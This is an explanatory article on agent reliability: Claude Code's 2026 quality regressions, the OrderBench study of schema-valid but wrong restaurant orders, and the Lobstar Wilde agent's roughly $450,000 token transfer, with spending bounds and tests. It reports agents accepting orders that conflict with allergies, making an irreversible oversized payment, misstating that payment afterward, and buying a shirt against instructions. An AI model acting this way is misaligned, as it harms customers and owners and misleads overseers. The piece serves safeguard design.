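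The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it cheaper to return to an old conversation. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches a processed copy, which makes the next request cheaper, but discards it after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays Cherny's example of a 900,000-token conversation left idle for an hour. The next request would have to be processed without the cache and could use up a significant part of the customer's allowance. The new code was supposed to shorten that request by deleting old reasoning once.

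Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. Claude continued editing files with less and less record of why it was doing so. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped later requests from using the cache, and Anthropic thinks this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

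This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code), end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. An experiment running only on internal servers and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning made it harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

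These idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, were quite ordinary for the software developer Simon Willison. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post named after Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 of his own sessions that had been idle for an hour or more. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

A fixed test could have caught the bug without calling a model. It would start a session with saved replies, move the clock forward by 61 minutes and send three messages. It would then check that the third request still contained Claude's reasoning from the first two replies. This test would be fast and repeatable, but somebody would have to think of testing an idle hour and run the test without the display change. Automated code review is another possible safeguard. When Anthropic reran its reviewer on the faulty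 change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

Anthropic made the third change on April 16, when it released Opus 4.7. The model tends to write at length, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression.

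While investigating the wider complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic does not state whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. If the pass rate started at 80%, for example, a relative drop of 3% would leave 77.6% and a drop of three points would leave 77%. Detecting either drop reliably from overall pass rates would take thousands of trials for each version of the prompt.

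Anthropic also doesn't give the number of trials or say how many other evaluations showed no drop, so this one could be a false alarm. A similar drop on two models makes that less likely, and deleting one line of a prompt has little downside, so it was reasonable to act on the result. The first tests may have missed the problem because they lacked the kind of task that suffered, or because they included too few trials of it.

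### What users noticed

Users' complaints led to both investigations, but they were hard to interpret. In 2025 the complaints began in early August, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, so it did not open an investigation until late August. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, highlighted an early notice in which Anthropic admitted to 56.5 hours of degraded answers. He found the admission notable because complaints that a model has become worse often turn out to be unfounded.

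The 2026 complaints had several overlapping causes. The lower effort setting and the idle-session bug were both live from March 26 to April 7 and affected different people, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

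One user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code before changing it to editing first. Her audit resembles the behavioural fingerprint in AgentAssay, but its data came from real work. Its weakest part was the measurement of reasoning. Cherny pointed out that Claude Code had stopped showing reasoning by default, so the stored files did not contain it, which probably affected the analysis. The audit also dated much of the decline in reasoning to February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later identified.

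### Remedies for four different causes

More testing would have helped with some of these failures but not others. The suite didn't test sessions left idle for an hour, and one test of that condition would have been more useful than thousands of extra trials on fresh sessions. The early misrouting changed the overall score too little to detect, so the team needed far more trials or a more sensitive measure. When staff used a build that differed from the public one, extra tests on the staff build could not have revealed a fault that it suppressed. Anthropic had measured the trade-off in the lower effort setting but misjudged it, and repeating the measurement would only have confirmed the number it already had.

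Anthropic announced these remedies in its two accounts:

| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | Is it a fixed test? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for unexpected characters before deployment | Missing condition | Yes |
| Evaluations that better separate working from broken servers | Effect too small to detect | Yes |
| A broad suite for each model at every change to the system prompt | Missing condition or small effect | Yes |
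| Continuous evaluations on production systems | Tested system differs from the public one | Yes, run where customers' requests run |
| More staff using the exact public build | Tested build differs from the public one | No |
| Waiting periods and gradual release | Any of the four, if someone measures the result | No |

Much of the remedy is therefore better static evaluation. Running the broad suite for each prompt change is especially sensible, because the best prompt varies with the model. Willison reported later in 2026 that Claude Code's system prompt had shrunk by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' results worse. Anthropic's course page *Continuous evals in CI* recommends running the suite on a schedule and whenever the agent's configuration changes. It also recommends that the team responsible for a production incident permanently add a test for it to the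 suite. This keeps the same fault from recurring unnoticed, but doesn't protect the first customers who encounter a new one.

Running a fixed suite on production systems avoids differences between the test setup and production. Anthropic advised in January 2026 that the agent in a test should work roughly as it does in production. Outsiders can also run a suite on the production system, since they have only the public product. That month, users on Hacker News discussed a daily test of Claude Code, and Thariq of the Claude Code team confirmed a fault that Anthropic had introduced on January 26 and rolled back on January 28.

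A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark behind the daily test, objected that the test apparently ran only 50 tasks once a day, and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Chance typically moves a score on 50 independent tasks by up to 7 percentage points, compared with at most 1.3 points for 300 tasks run five times. The co-author also thought overloaded servers might explain some of the variation. Another user replied that the test should measure that effect, which is right if the aim is to know what customers are getting.

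In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and continues only if the new version is no worse. This tests the public build on real work, including conditions that nobody thought to put in the test suite, and can collect thousands of trials quickly. However, live requests come without correct answers, so the company has to rely on indirect signs, such as complaints, repeated requests, cost or users undoing the agent's edits. Any fault also affects some customers, although far fewer than in a full release.

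Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups before the 2025 faults. The misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks before the share rose, which resembled an accidental gradual release. It gave no effective warning because nobody was comparing those requests with the others. A 30-minute trial can't reveal a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity, however many users take part. If the company releases several changes at once, it also needs to record which users have which version, or it won't know which change to reverse.

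By October 2026, Claude Code had a longer release path. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes automated tests and reviews before a change is merged into the main code. Anthropic's employees then use the change behind a switch that engineers can quickly turn off. The change reaches customers on the "latest" channel before those on the "stable" channel, while its author and the engineer on call watch for problems.

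Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, and the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but it does not show that there were fewer bad releases. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would have risen by a fifth. The share also includes only changes that somebody recognised as faulty, so a regression like the early misrouting would be missing until someone had traced the cause.

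## Orders in valid form but with wrong content: the OrderBench experiment

Model providers can now ensure that an agent's output almost always passes a schema check like the refund shop's. This has removed a common cause of breakdowns, but it has also made a passed check weak evidence that the agent understood the request. A May 2026 experiment with restaurant orders shows how weak that evidence is.

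### What a schema can require

Agents usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. JSON Schema is the standard language for writing schemas. A schema can set fields, types and permitted values. It can also forbid extra fields, limit a number to a range, and require text to match a pattern, such as the digits and hyphens of a date.

Suppose a restaurant's agent has to write orders with three fields:

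| Field | Type | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| item | Text | "vegan bowl", "classic burger", "fries" |
| quantity | Whole number | 1 to 9 |
| size | Text | "small", "large" |

The object `{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 2, "size": "large"}` satisfies this schema. A quantity of "two" has the wrong type, a quantity of 12 is out of range, and "pizza" is not on the list.

Software can check the finished object and prompt the model again if the object is invalid. Constrained decoding instead prevents the model from producing an invalid object. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid object, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

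Say the model has written `{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": ` and gives a probability of 50% to 2, 20% to 1, and 30% to a quotation mark, which would begin the word "two". A number can't start with a quotation mark, so the software excludes it. The probability of 2 rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, and that of 1 to about 29%. Both numbers satisfy the schema, so this process doesn't favour the one the customer asked for.

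### From under 40% to 100%, with exceptions

OpenAI made constrained decoding a standard feature of its models in August 2024. Its earlier "JSON mode" produced valid JSON, but not necessarily with the fields the developer needed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a GPT-4 version from June 2023 matched complex schemas in less than 40% of the company's tests. Training a newer model, GPT-4o, to understand schemas raised this to 93%, and constrained decoding raised it to 100%. The last seven points matter for agents because, if each tool call has an independent 93% chance of being valid, all the calls in a 20-call task have only a 23% chance of being valid.

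OpenAI listed several exceptions. The model may refuse a request, or its reply may reach the length limit and stop halfway through an object. The values inside a valid object can also be wrong. Finally, the feature supports only part of the JSON Schema language.

In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the language six such systems support, using 9,558 schemas collected mostly from real software. OpenAI's system accepted 89% of the schemas for function calls, the kind agents use most, and all its outputs for them were valid. It accepted only 9% of a set of difficult schemas from GitHub, again with valid outputs. Guidance, an open-source system, accepted 60% of the difficult schemas but produced valid output for only 41%.

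A system that accepts a schema but ignores part of it is more dangerous than one that rejects the schema, because a developer notices a rejection at once. Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source systems on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar rejected very few schemas but allowed at least one forbidden output in 38 categories. Guidance allowed forbidden output in one category but failed to process some schemas in 25. Current versions may well do better than those of early 2025. Developers can catch outputs that break ignored rules by running an ordinary schema validator on the finished output, which takes almost no time.

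Constrained decoding can even save time. If the fields in the restaurant's schema have a fixed order, the text between two values is always the same, so the software can insert it without running the model. With this shortcut, Guidance took about 6 milliseconds per token on the function-call schemas, compared with 15 for the model alone.

### 300 orders and four models

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested how often an order in valid form is also correct. The test set, OrderBench, contains 300 restaurant orders. Each is a single customer message built from a handwritten template. Code generates the one correct answer for each order without using a language model. The menu has seven items with sizes, permitted additions and removals, allergens and dietary labels.

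The agent must return an object with five fields: the order's status, the items, the customer's constraints (such as an allergy), a question for the customer, and the agent's reasons. The status can be "accepted", "needs clarification" or "rejected" on safety grounds.

Li ran four open models on all 300 orders in two modes, for a total of 2,400 calls. In prompt-only mode, the prompt contained the schema and asked for only JSON. Schema mode used the same prompt, but the provider also enforced the schema. The temperature was zero throughout.

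Semantic success requires the object to have the right status and to record exactly the allergies and dietary needs that the customer stated. If the agent should accept the order, the items, quantities, sizes, additions, removals and special instructions must also be exactly right. For any other order, the list of items must be empty.

An unsafe acceptance is an order that the agent accepts although it must not go to the kitchen, because it conflicts with a stated allergy or diet or includes an item or addition that the restaurant doesn't offer. An order that leaves out a default size is a semantic failure but not an unsafe acceptance.

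| Model | Mode | Valid form | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Schema | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Prompt only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Schema | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Schema | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt only | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
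| Gemma-2-2B | Schema | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In schema mode, all four models scored perfectly on form, but their semantic success rates ranged from 2.0% to 81.3%. A developer who looked only at the schema check could not have told the best model from the worst.

Enforcing the schema helped Llama most. Llama produced 94 more valid objects than in prompt-only mode but only 13 more correct ones, and the second gain could be chance. Its unsafe acceptances fell from 40 to 25, which is very unlikely to be chance. For GPT-OSS, neither the fall from one unsafe acceptance to none nor the small drop in semantic success is evidence of a real effect.

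The categories, with 30 orders each, show where the models failed. These figures are for schema mode:

| Category | Semantic success, all four models | Semantic success, GPT-OSS | Unsafe acceptances, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple order | 43% | 93% | 0% |
| Quantity and size | 49% | 100% | 0% |
| Removal, such as "no onion" | 33% | 63% | 0% |
| Change to only some of the items | 19% | 70% | 0% |
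| Change shared by several items | 39% | 83% | 0% |
| Allergy, but the order can be made safe | 31% | 73% | 7% |
| Allergy conflict | 35% | 93% | 36% |
| Dietary conflict | 28% | 37% | 26% |
| Item not available | 48% | 100% | 52% |
| Addition not available | 48% | 100% | 41% |

All the unsafe acceptances came from the last five categories, which contain 150 orders. Gemma wrongly accepted 125 of these risky orders, or 83%, twice its rate for the whole test. The overall rate depends on the proportion of risky orders in the test. If only one order in 20 were risky, as might happen in a real restaurant, Gemma's overall rate would be about 4%, even though it would handle allergies just as badly.

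GPT-OSS unsafely accepted none of the 150 risky orders, but by the 3/n bound, its true rate of such errors on orders like Li's could be as high as about 2%.

### Two vegan bowls, one with avocado

One customer orders: "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." The correct object has two entries, a bowl with avocado and a plain one. In schema mode, Qwen3 returned a single entry with a quantity of 2 and avocado as an addition, so both bowls would have avocado.

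The order passes the schema check because every field is present and has the right type, and 2 is a permitted quantity. As the next layer, Li recommends a domain verifier, which checks an output against business facts and rules in code. The restaurant's verifier would look up the vegan bowl on the menu and check that avocado is a permitted addition. It would then compare the ingredients with the customer's allergies and diet. Two bowls with avocado break none of these rules, so the order passes again.

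A verifier that knows only the menu and the rules can't detect this kind of error, although Li presents domain verification as the remedy for it too. OrderBench's scoring code detected it by comparing the order with the correct answer. A restaurant has such answers only for the orders in its test suite, where a regression test with this exact sentence would catch the fault before release. When a real customer orders, the best check is to read the order back and wait for her to agree. Code should write that summary from the order object, because a summary by the model might describe the order she wanted instead of the one the kitchen will get.

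A domain verifier works much better on another order from the test: "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." Gemma accepted it in valid form. A verifier would find peanuts in both the customer's constraints and the noodles' allergens, and block the order.

This works only if the model has copied the allergy into the constraints field. Across the four models, 4.7% of schema-mode answers did not preserve an allergy correctly. To avoid relying on the model, a restaurant can take allergies from the customer's account or from a separate question on the order page.

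Some rules could go into either the schema or the verifier. Qwen3 accepted a classic burger with pineapple, which the restaurant doesn't offer. A stricter schema could prevent the model from writing "pineapple" by listing the permitted additions. However, constrained decoding would then push the model towards something the schema permits, and the customer might get a burger with the wrong topping. If the model is free to write "pineapple", the verifier can detect the problem and have the agent ask the customer. Of the 193 unsafe acceptances in schema mode, 111 came from orders for something the restaurant didn't have. A verifier can also check facts that change from minute to minute, such as stock or an account balance, which a fixed schema cannot contain.

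Li advises developers to make the verifier fail closed, which means that an order doesn't go through if the verifier finds a problem or breaks down. The agent should then ask the customer instead of letting software repair safety-critical fields. For example, one customer in the test wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries. Software could resolve that conflict by removing the sauce or by deleting the allergy.

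### How far the result carries

OrderBench is good evidence that orders in valid form can have almost any level of accuracy, but weak evidence of how accurate a restaurant's agent would be today. The orders are synthetic, the menu is tiny, and no customer answers a question or changes her mind. Li used one prompt and one provider, and ran each order once per mode. Li tested no leading closed models, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both from 2024, are small models that few developers would now choose for this job.

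Exact scoring also makes the stronger results look worse than they were. In schema mode, GPT-OSS chose the right status for 296 of the 300 orders, but 56 orders counted as semantic failures. Four of those had the wrong status, and the other 52 had the right status but some wrong detail. Some of those details matter, such as a missing "no onion", but others may have no effect on the meal. The count of unsafe acceptances is less sensitive to this strictness and more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

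*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 models, including leading closed ones. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to answer in JSON. The 5,000 main tasks use Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 use text from scanned documents and 115 use meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of individual values right, but it got every value right in only 46.9% of records.

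In one meeting transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35". Neither a schema check nor a domain verifier would catch this error, since both ranges are plausible.

The gap between valid form and correct content is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. A value counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", and the right items in a different order also lose points. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. The researchers disabled reasoning or set it to the minimum, so the models had little chance to work through a difficult passage before answering. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4. The researchers work for JigsawStack, which sells a competing model for this kind of extraction. They ranked that model sixth, so they didn't skew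 the ranking in its favour, but they do benefit if general models look unreliable.

The main test supplied the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. In a smaller test on the meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues enforced it for three models. The change in the share of correct values ranged from −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points, which agrees with OrderBench. Oddly, GPT-5.4's rate of valid form fell from 86.9% to 80.8% under enforcement. Some of these failures might be replies cut off at the 2,048-token limit.

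### Whether a forced format harms reasoning

Requiring a format may also make a model's answers worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely* that models reasoned significantly worse under format restrictions. When asked to join the last letters of four names, Llama-3-8B got about 70% right in ordinary text but under 10% in JSON.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt traced this gap mainly to the prompts. Kurt works for .txt, which sells constrained decoding software, but anyone can check the published prompt, which told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. When Kurt gave the model a clear JSON prompt, it scored 73% without enforcement and 77% with it.

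Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed Kurt's finding for Llama but found a task where it didn't hold for GPT-4o-mini. The model had to keep track of objects that people swapped. It scored 95% in ordinary text and 90% with an enforced schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, it scored 93% in ordinary text and 66% with the schema.

Castillo's comparison doesn't show whether the loss came from asking for JSON or from enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two by keeping the prompt the same and switching enforcement on and off. On maths, science and logic questions, six open models averaged 61.5% in ordinary text. They averaged 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request.

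Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, or when software enforced JSON. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on maths when software enforced XML instead. In the answer field, it wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" rather than solving the problem.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little harm from enforcement itself. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a correct answer of T tokens. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step t on the way to that answer. Then

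P(correct, enforced) = P(correct, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Z can't exceed 1, so enforcement can't make the correct answer less likely. In the bowls example, Z was 0.7, so enforcement raised the probability of writing 2 from 50% to 71%. The proof assumes that the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same, and that the schema permits the correct answer. In experiments with open models, enforcement matched or beat free output when the prompt and format were the same. Restricting the permitted answers, for example to exactly four letters, helped more than enforcing the format alone.

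The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, which hides a risk. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write "89,000" where the schema requires a plain number. The software excludes the comma, so the model may continue with a zero and produce 890000. Under the proof's scoring, this loses nothing because "89,000" was already a failure. But 890000 is much worse for a shop that pays refunds, because its software would accept that number, while it would reject "89,000" or perhaps read it correctly.

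*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how this replaces visible errors with hidden ones in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main test, which covered 15,000 answers from three models, enforcing a schema raised the share of answers in valid form from 61.5% to 100%. The share that were valid but wrong, which a schema check would not catch, rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, while the share that were both valid and right barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) found a similar pattern when 22 models extracted data from emails. The prompting methods that secured valid structure in weaker models also led to more wrong values.

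In Ray's test with a calendar tool, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 200 calls in each mode, and all of them were valid. With the format only in the prompt, 91.5% of the calls would have created the right meeting, compared with 48.0% under an enforced schema. In one case, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a 180-minute meeting. Of the 104 failures under the enforced schema, 102 had only the duration wrong.

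Excluding invalid tokens is unlikely to explain this. If all the free calls already satisfied the schema, the software had almost nothing to exclude, and the two modes should have produced nearly the same calls. Something else probably differed, such as the prompt or a decoder rule about spacing or field order that wasn't in the schema. The errors were also concentrated in one field, which looks more like a specific fault than a general loss of reasoning. Ray treats the loss as a property of the model, schema and serving software together, and one of the other models did score differently on two serving programs. Whatever the cause, the lesson for developers is to run the regression suite with the schema and decoder that customers will get.

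The researchers largely agree that the remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and put only the result into the required format. When Lee and colleagues used a second call for the formatting, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. In Ray's small trial with four models, the method raised the share of usable correct answers from 26.8% to 40.7%, and every object was still valid.

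### What schema adherence is good for

An enforced schema is well worth having for an agent that calls tools. It prevents most of the malformed calls that would otherwise need retries, and it largely stops a new model version from breaking the surrounding software by changing its output format, as GPT-4 did in 2023. It also makes a domain verifier practical, because code can easily check an "additions" field against a menu but can't reliably find the additions in a paragraph of prose.

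The schema should give the model a way to decline. OrderBench's status field does this by allowing "needs clarification". If the only valid output were a list of items, the model would have to order something even when a customer asks for pineapple on a burger. Limits that never change, such as a maximum quantity, also belong in the schema, and the tool should check them again before it acts.

Once a provider enforces the schema, a developer learns very little about a new version of the agent from the schema check. The check may still catch a reply that stopped halfway or a rule that the decoder ignored, but its pass rate will stay near 100% whether the new version is better or worse. The regression suite therefore needs orders with known correct answers. Li also recommends saving each output with the verifier's decision, which lets a team track the share of orders the verifier blocks. If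 that share rises from 2% one week to 6% after a model update, the team has good reason to look for a regression, even though every order was in valid form.

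## A transfer with no upper limit: the Lobstar Wilde loss

On February 22, 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token, worth roughly 450,000 dollars on paper, to a stranger on the social network X. The gift should have been about 300 dollars. The transfer was in valid form, like the bad restaurant orders in OrderBench, but in this case checking the amount against an upper limit would have stopped it.

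The developer, Nik Pash, explained the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He ran the agent on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, and gave it an X account and a wallet holding $50,000. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token for people who begged in replies to its posts.

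The failure began with a tool call whose name was longer than 200 characters. Pash doesn't know what produced it. The model provider checks each request before the model receives it, and rejected the one containing this name with the message "String should have at most 200 characters". The agent's software sent the conversation, including the bad name, with every request, so all the later requests failed too. The agent had been idle for more than six hours when Pash noticed.

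When a conversation gets long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to files, then has the model summarise the conversation to shorten it. Pash tried to start a summary by hand, but this also needed a model call, which failed with the same error, so he had to open a new session. The new session still had the agent's files, which described its character and tools, but nothing from the old conversation. The agent had never written down that it held 52 million tokens.

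Pash told the agent to read its old messages to catch up. It relearned from them that it gave tokens to people who begged, but not that it already owned some. A user then asked for 4 SOL (a cryptocurrency), worth about 320 dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about 300 dollars' worth of its token, looked up its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase, and sent them. At the price used to calculate the 450,000-dollar figure, 300 dollars would have bought only about 35,000 tokens.

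### What the tokens were worth

ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the tokens were worth about 250,000 dollars when the agent sent them and 440,000 dollars after the price had risen. The agent's own post also gave the first figure. HodlFM, another cryptocurrency news site, reported a value of 441,788 dollars at the time of the transfer. All these figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price. Nobody could have sold 52 million tokens at that price, because there were too few buyers. The recipient got about 40,000 dollars for them, and the sale briefly pushed the market value of all existing tokens down to about 600,000 dollars.

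Anyone can look up the transfer on the public blockchain, but the explanation for it depends on Pash's own reading of the agent's logs. He also had some incentive to tell a good story, since the publicity increased trading and the agent's wallet received a fee on every trade.

A user on X suggested that the cause was a decimal error: the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number from other software and sent 52.439 million. Such errors do happen, because token software often stores amounts in tiny units. Wharton's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* describes how a company created 300 trillion digital dollars instead of 300 million. But the theory is an outsider's speculation, and a decimal error would have matched the agent's whole holding only by coincidence, whereas Pash's account explains why the agent sent everything. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers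 Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor, gives a third explanation, that the agent misread the request.

A 500-dollar limit would have blocked the transfer at any of the reported values, whichever explanation is right. Bounds checks are appealing in large part because a developer can limit the size of an error without foreseeing its cause.

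### The limit that existed and the limit that didn't

The 200-character limit worked as written, and the provider was right to enforce it because a longer tool name is almost certainly an error. The damage occurred because OpenClaw kept the rejected entry in the conversation and sent it again. It could have checked the name before saving it, or removed the entry after the rejection and carried on. OpenClaw also saved the agent's memory only before a summary, so it had no way to save it after a crash. A developer could test for these problems by inserting a tool call with a 201-character name and checking that the agent still answers the next message and can still report what it owns.

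Nothing limited the amount of a transfer. The 50,000 dollars that Pash put into the wallet did not cap the possible loss, because strangers had given Lobstar Wilde tokens worth, on paper, several times that amount. Fireblocks, a company that stores cryptocurrency for businesses, recommends keeping an agent's balance small because it considers the balance a hard ceiling on what the agent can spend. That works only if nobody else adds money to the wallet.

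### Four kinds of bounds

A fixed bound is the same for every transfer. A relative bound depends on another number, such as the sum requested. A cumulative bound applies to a total over time, and a resource bound limits the agent's steps, time or model fees. The table applies an example of each to Lobstar Wilde's transfer.

| Bound | Example | What the check needs to know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
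| Fixed | At most 500 dollars per transfer | The token's current price | Blocked |
| Relative | At most 1.1 times the sum requested, here 352 dollars | The request and current prices | Blocked |
| Cumulative | At most 2,000 dollars a day | Everything sent so far that day, and current prices | Blocked |
| Resource | At most 30 tool calls, 10 minutes and 5 dollars in model fees per request | Running counts | Allowed |

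A schema can express only the fixed bound, and only in the field's unit. If the field holds a number of tokens, the schema can cap that number but not the tokens' changing dollar value. Standard JSON Schema can't compare an amount with a sum in another message, and it validates one output at a time, so it can't keep a daily total. Resource use doesn't appear in the output, so the software around the model has to count it.

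Barke and Murali describe a shopping agent whose purchases are each acceptable but together cost more than the user's budget. They propose a monitor that keeps a running total and rejects any purchase that would exceed the budget. They also warn that facts the agent looked up earlier may be out of date. A dollar cap should therefore use a price the tool fetches just before payment, rather than one from the model's memory.

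A relative bound is only as reliable as the number it is based on. If a beggar asks for 4,000 SOL, a limit of 1.1 times the request allows a transfer of about 352,000 dollars. The model is not a reliable source for the number either. In its post about the accident, the agent wrote that it had tried to send four dollars, although the request was for 4 SOL. A relative bound suits the refund shop much better because the order total comes from the shop's own database. Lobstar Wilde also needed a fixed or cumulative bound.

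The transfer took only a few steps, so a resource bound would have allowed it. Resource bounds help with other failures, such as an agent that retries a hopeless task all night. A lower bound on activity can also help: one that alerted Pash after ten minutes without activity would have revealed the crash hours earlier.

Another check, which Pash himself mentions, is for the tool to read the balance before and after a purchase and report the difference as the amount bought. This would have shown the agent that it had bought far fewer than 52 million tokens, but it would not catch a decimal error or a misread request.

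### What still gets through

With only the 500-dollar cap, the agent could still have given away the same tokens in 900 transfers. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), Cloudflare's wallet product has the same gap because its spending controls limit single payments but not sequences of them.

A cap for each recipient doesn't limit total spending if new recipients keep appearing. Dakota, a payments company, points out that each new payee brings a new budget, so it requires a limit on the total before a customer can add a payee to an agent's list. Lobstar Wilde would have faced the same problem, because new people asked for money in its replies all day.

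A cap on the daily total closes the gap, but somebody who learns how to fool the agent can still collect the full amount every day. At 2,000 dollars a day, that is 60,000 dollars in a month. The owner should get an alert when the agent repeatedly comes close to the cap.

None of these limits stops an agent from sending the right amount to the wrong person. A transfer of exactly 320 dollars for an uncle who may not exist would have passed all four checks. Company cards have the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still buy something it had no authority to buy.

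In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The price is within the limit, and the shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. Luitel suggests turning the instruction into a signed rule that the shop checks at checkout. That would stop the shirt order, but such a rule can't verify a stranger's claim that an uncle has tetanus.

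A list of approved recipients is the usual answer to this problem. The refund shop can use the strictest version and send each refund only to the card that paid for the order. A list would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to give money to strangers, so its owner can only set the daily cap at an amount he is willing to lose to people who lie to the agent.

### Testing a limit and enforcing it

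Suppose Pash had run 50 test conversations before giving the agent its wallet, and had checked that it never sent more than 500 dollars. The agent might well have passed them all, because a test wallet is unlikely to hold a large balance that the agent has forgotten. The same 500-dollar check inside the transfer tool would have blocked the real transfer.

The code that enforces the limit also needs testing. Developers can do this by calling the tool directly, without a model. In boundary-value testing, they try values at the limit, just below it and just above it, because mistakes such as writing "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" affect only these values.

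| Situation | Transfer in dollars | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 500 per transfer | 499.99 | Allowed |
| Cap of 500 per transfer | 500.00 | Allowed |
| Cap of 500 per transfer | 500.01 | Rejected |
| Daily cap of 2,000, with 1,900 already sent | 100.00 | Allowed |
| Daily cap of 2,000, with 1,900 already sent | 100.01 | Rejected |
| Daily cap of 2,000, with 1,900 already sent | Two of 100.00 at the same moment | One allowed, one rejected |
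| The price service is down | 10.00 | Rejected |

As with Chronicle's recorded refund, replaying only the real transfer would not reveal a cap set too high. The two simultaneous transfers test whether the tool reserves money before it pays. If the tool checks both transfers against a total of 1,900 before adding either one, both go through. For each rejection, the test should also confirm that the balance hasn't changed, since a tool can return an error and pay anyway.

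Testing at the boundary also catches mistakes about units. AP2, a Google-led protocol for agent payments, lets a user sign a "mandate" with limits that other companies then check. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A developer who copies the example expecting a limit of about 100 dollars may get a limit of about one dollar. The opposite mistake makes the limit 100 times too high, and it may go unnoticed until the agent reaches that limit.

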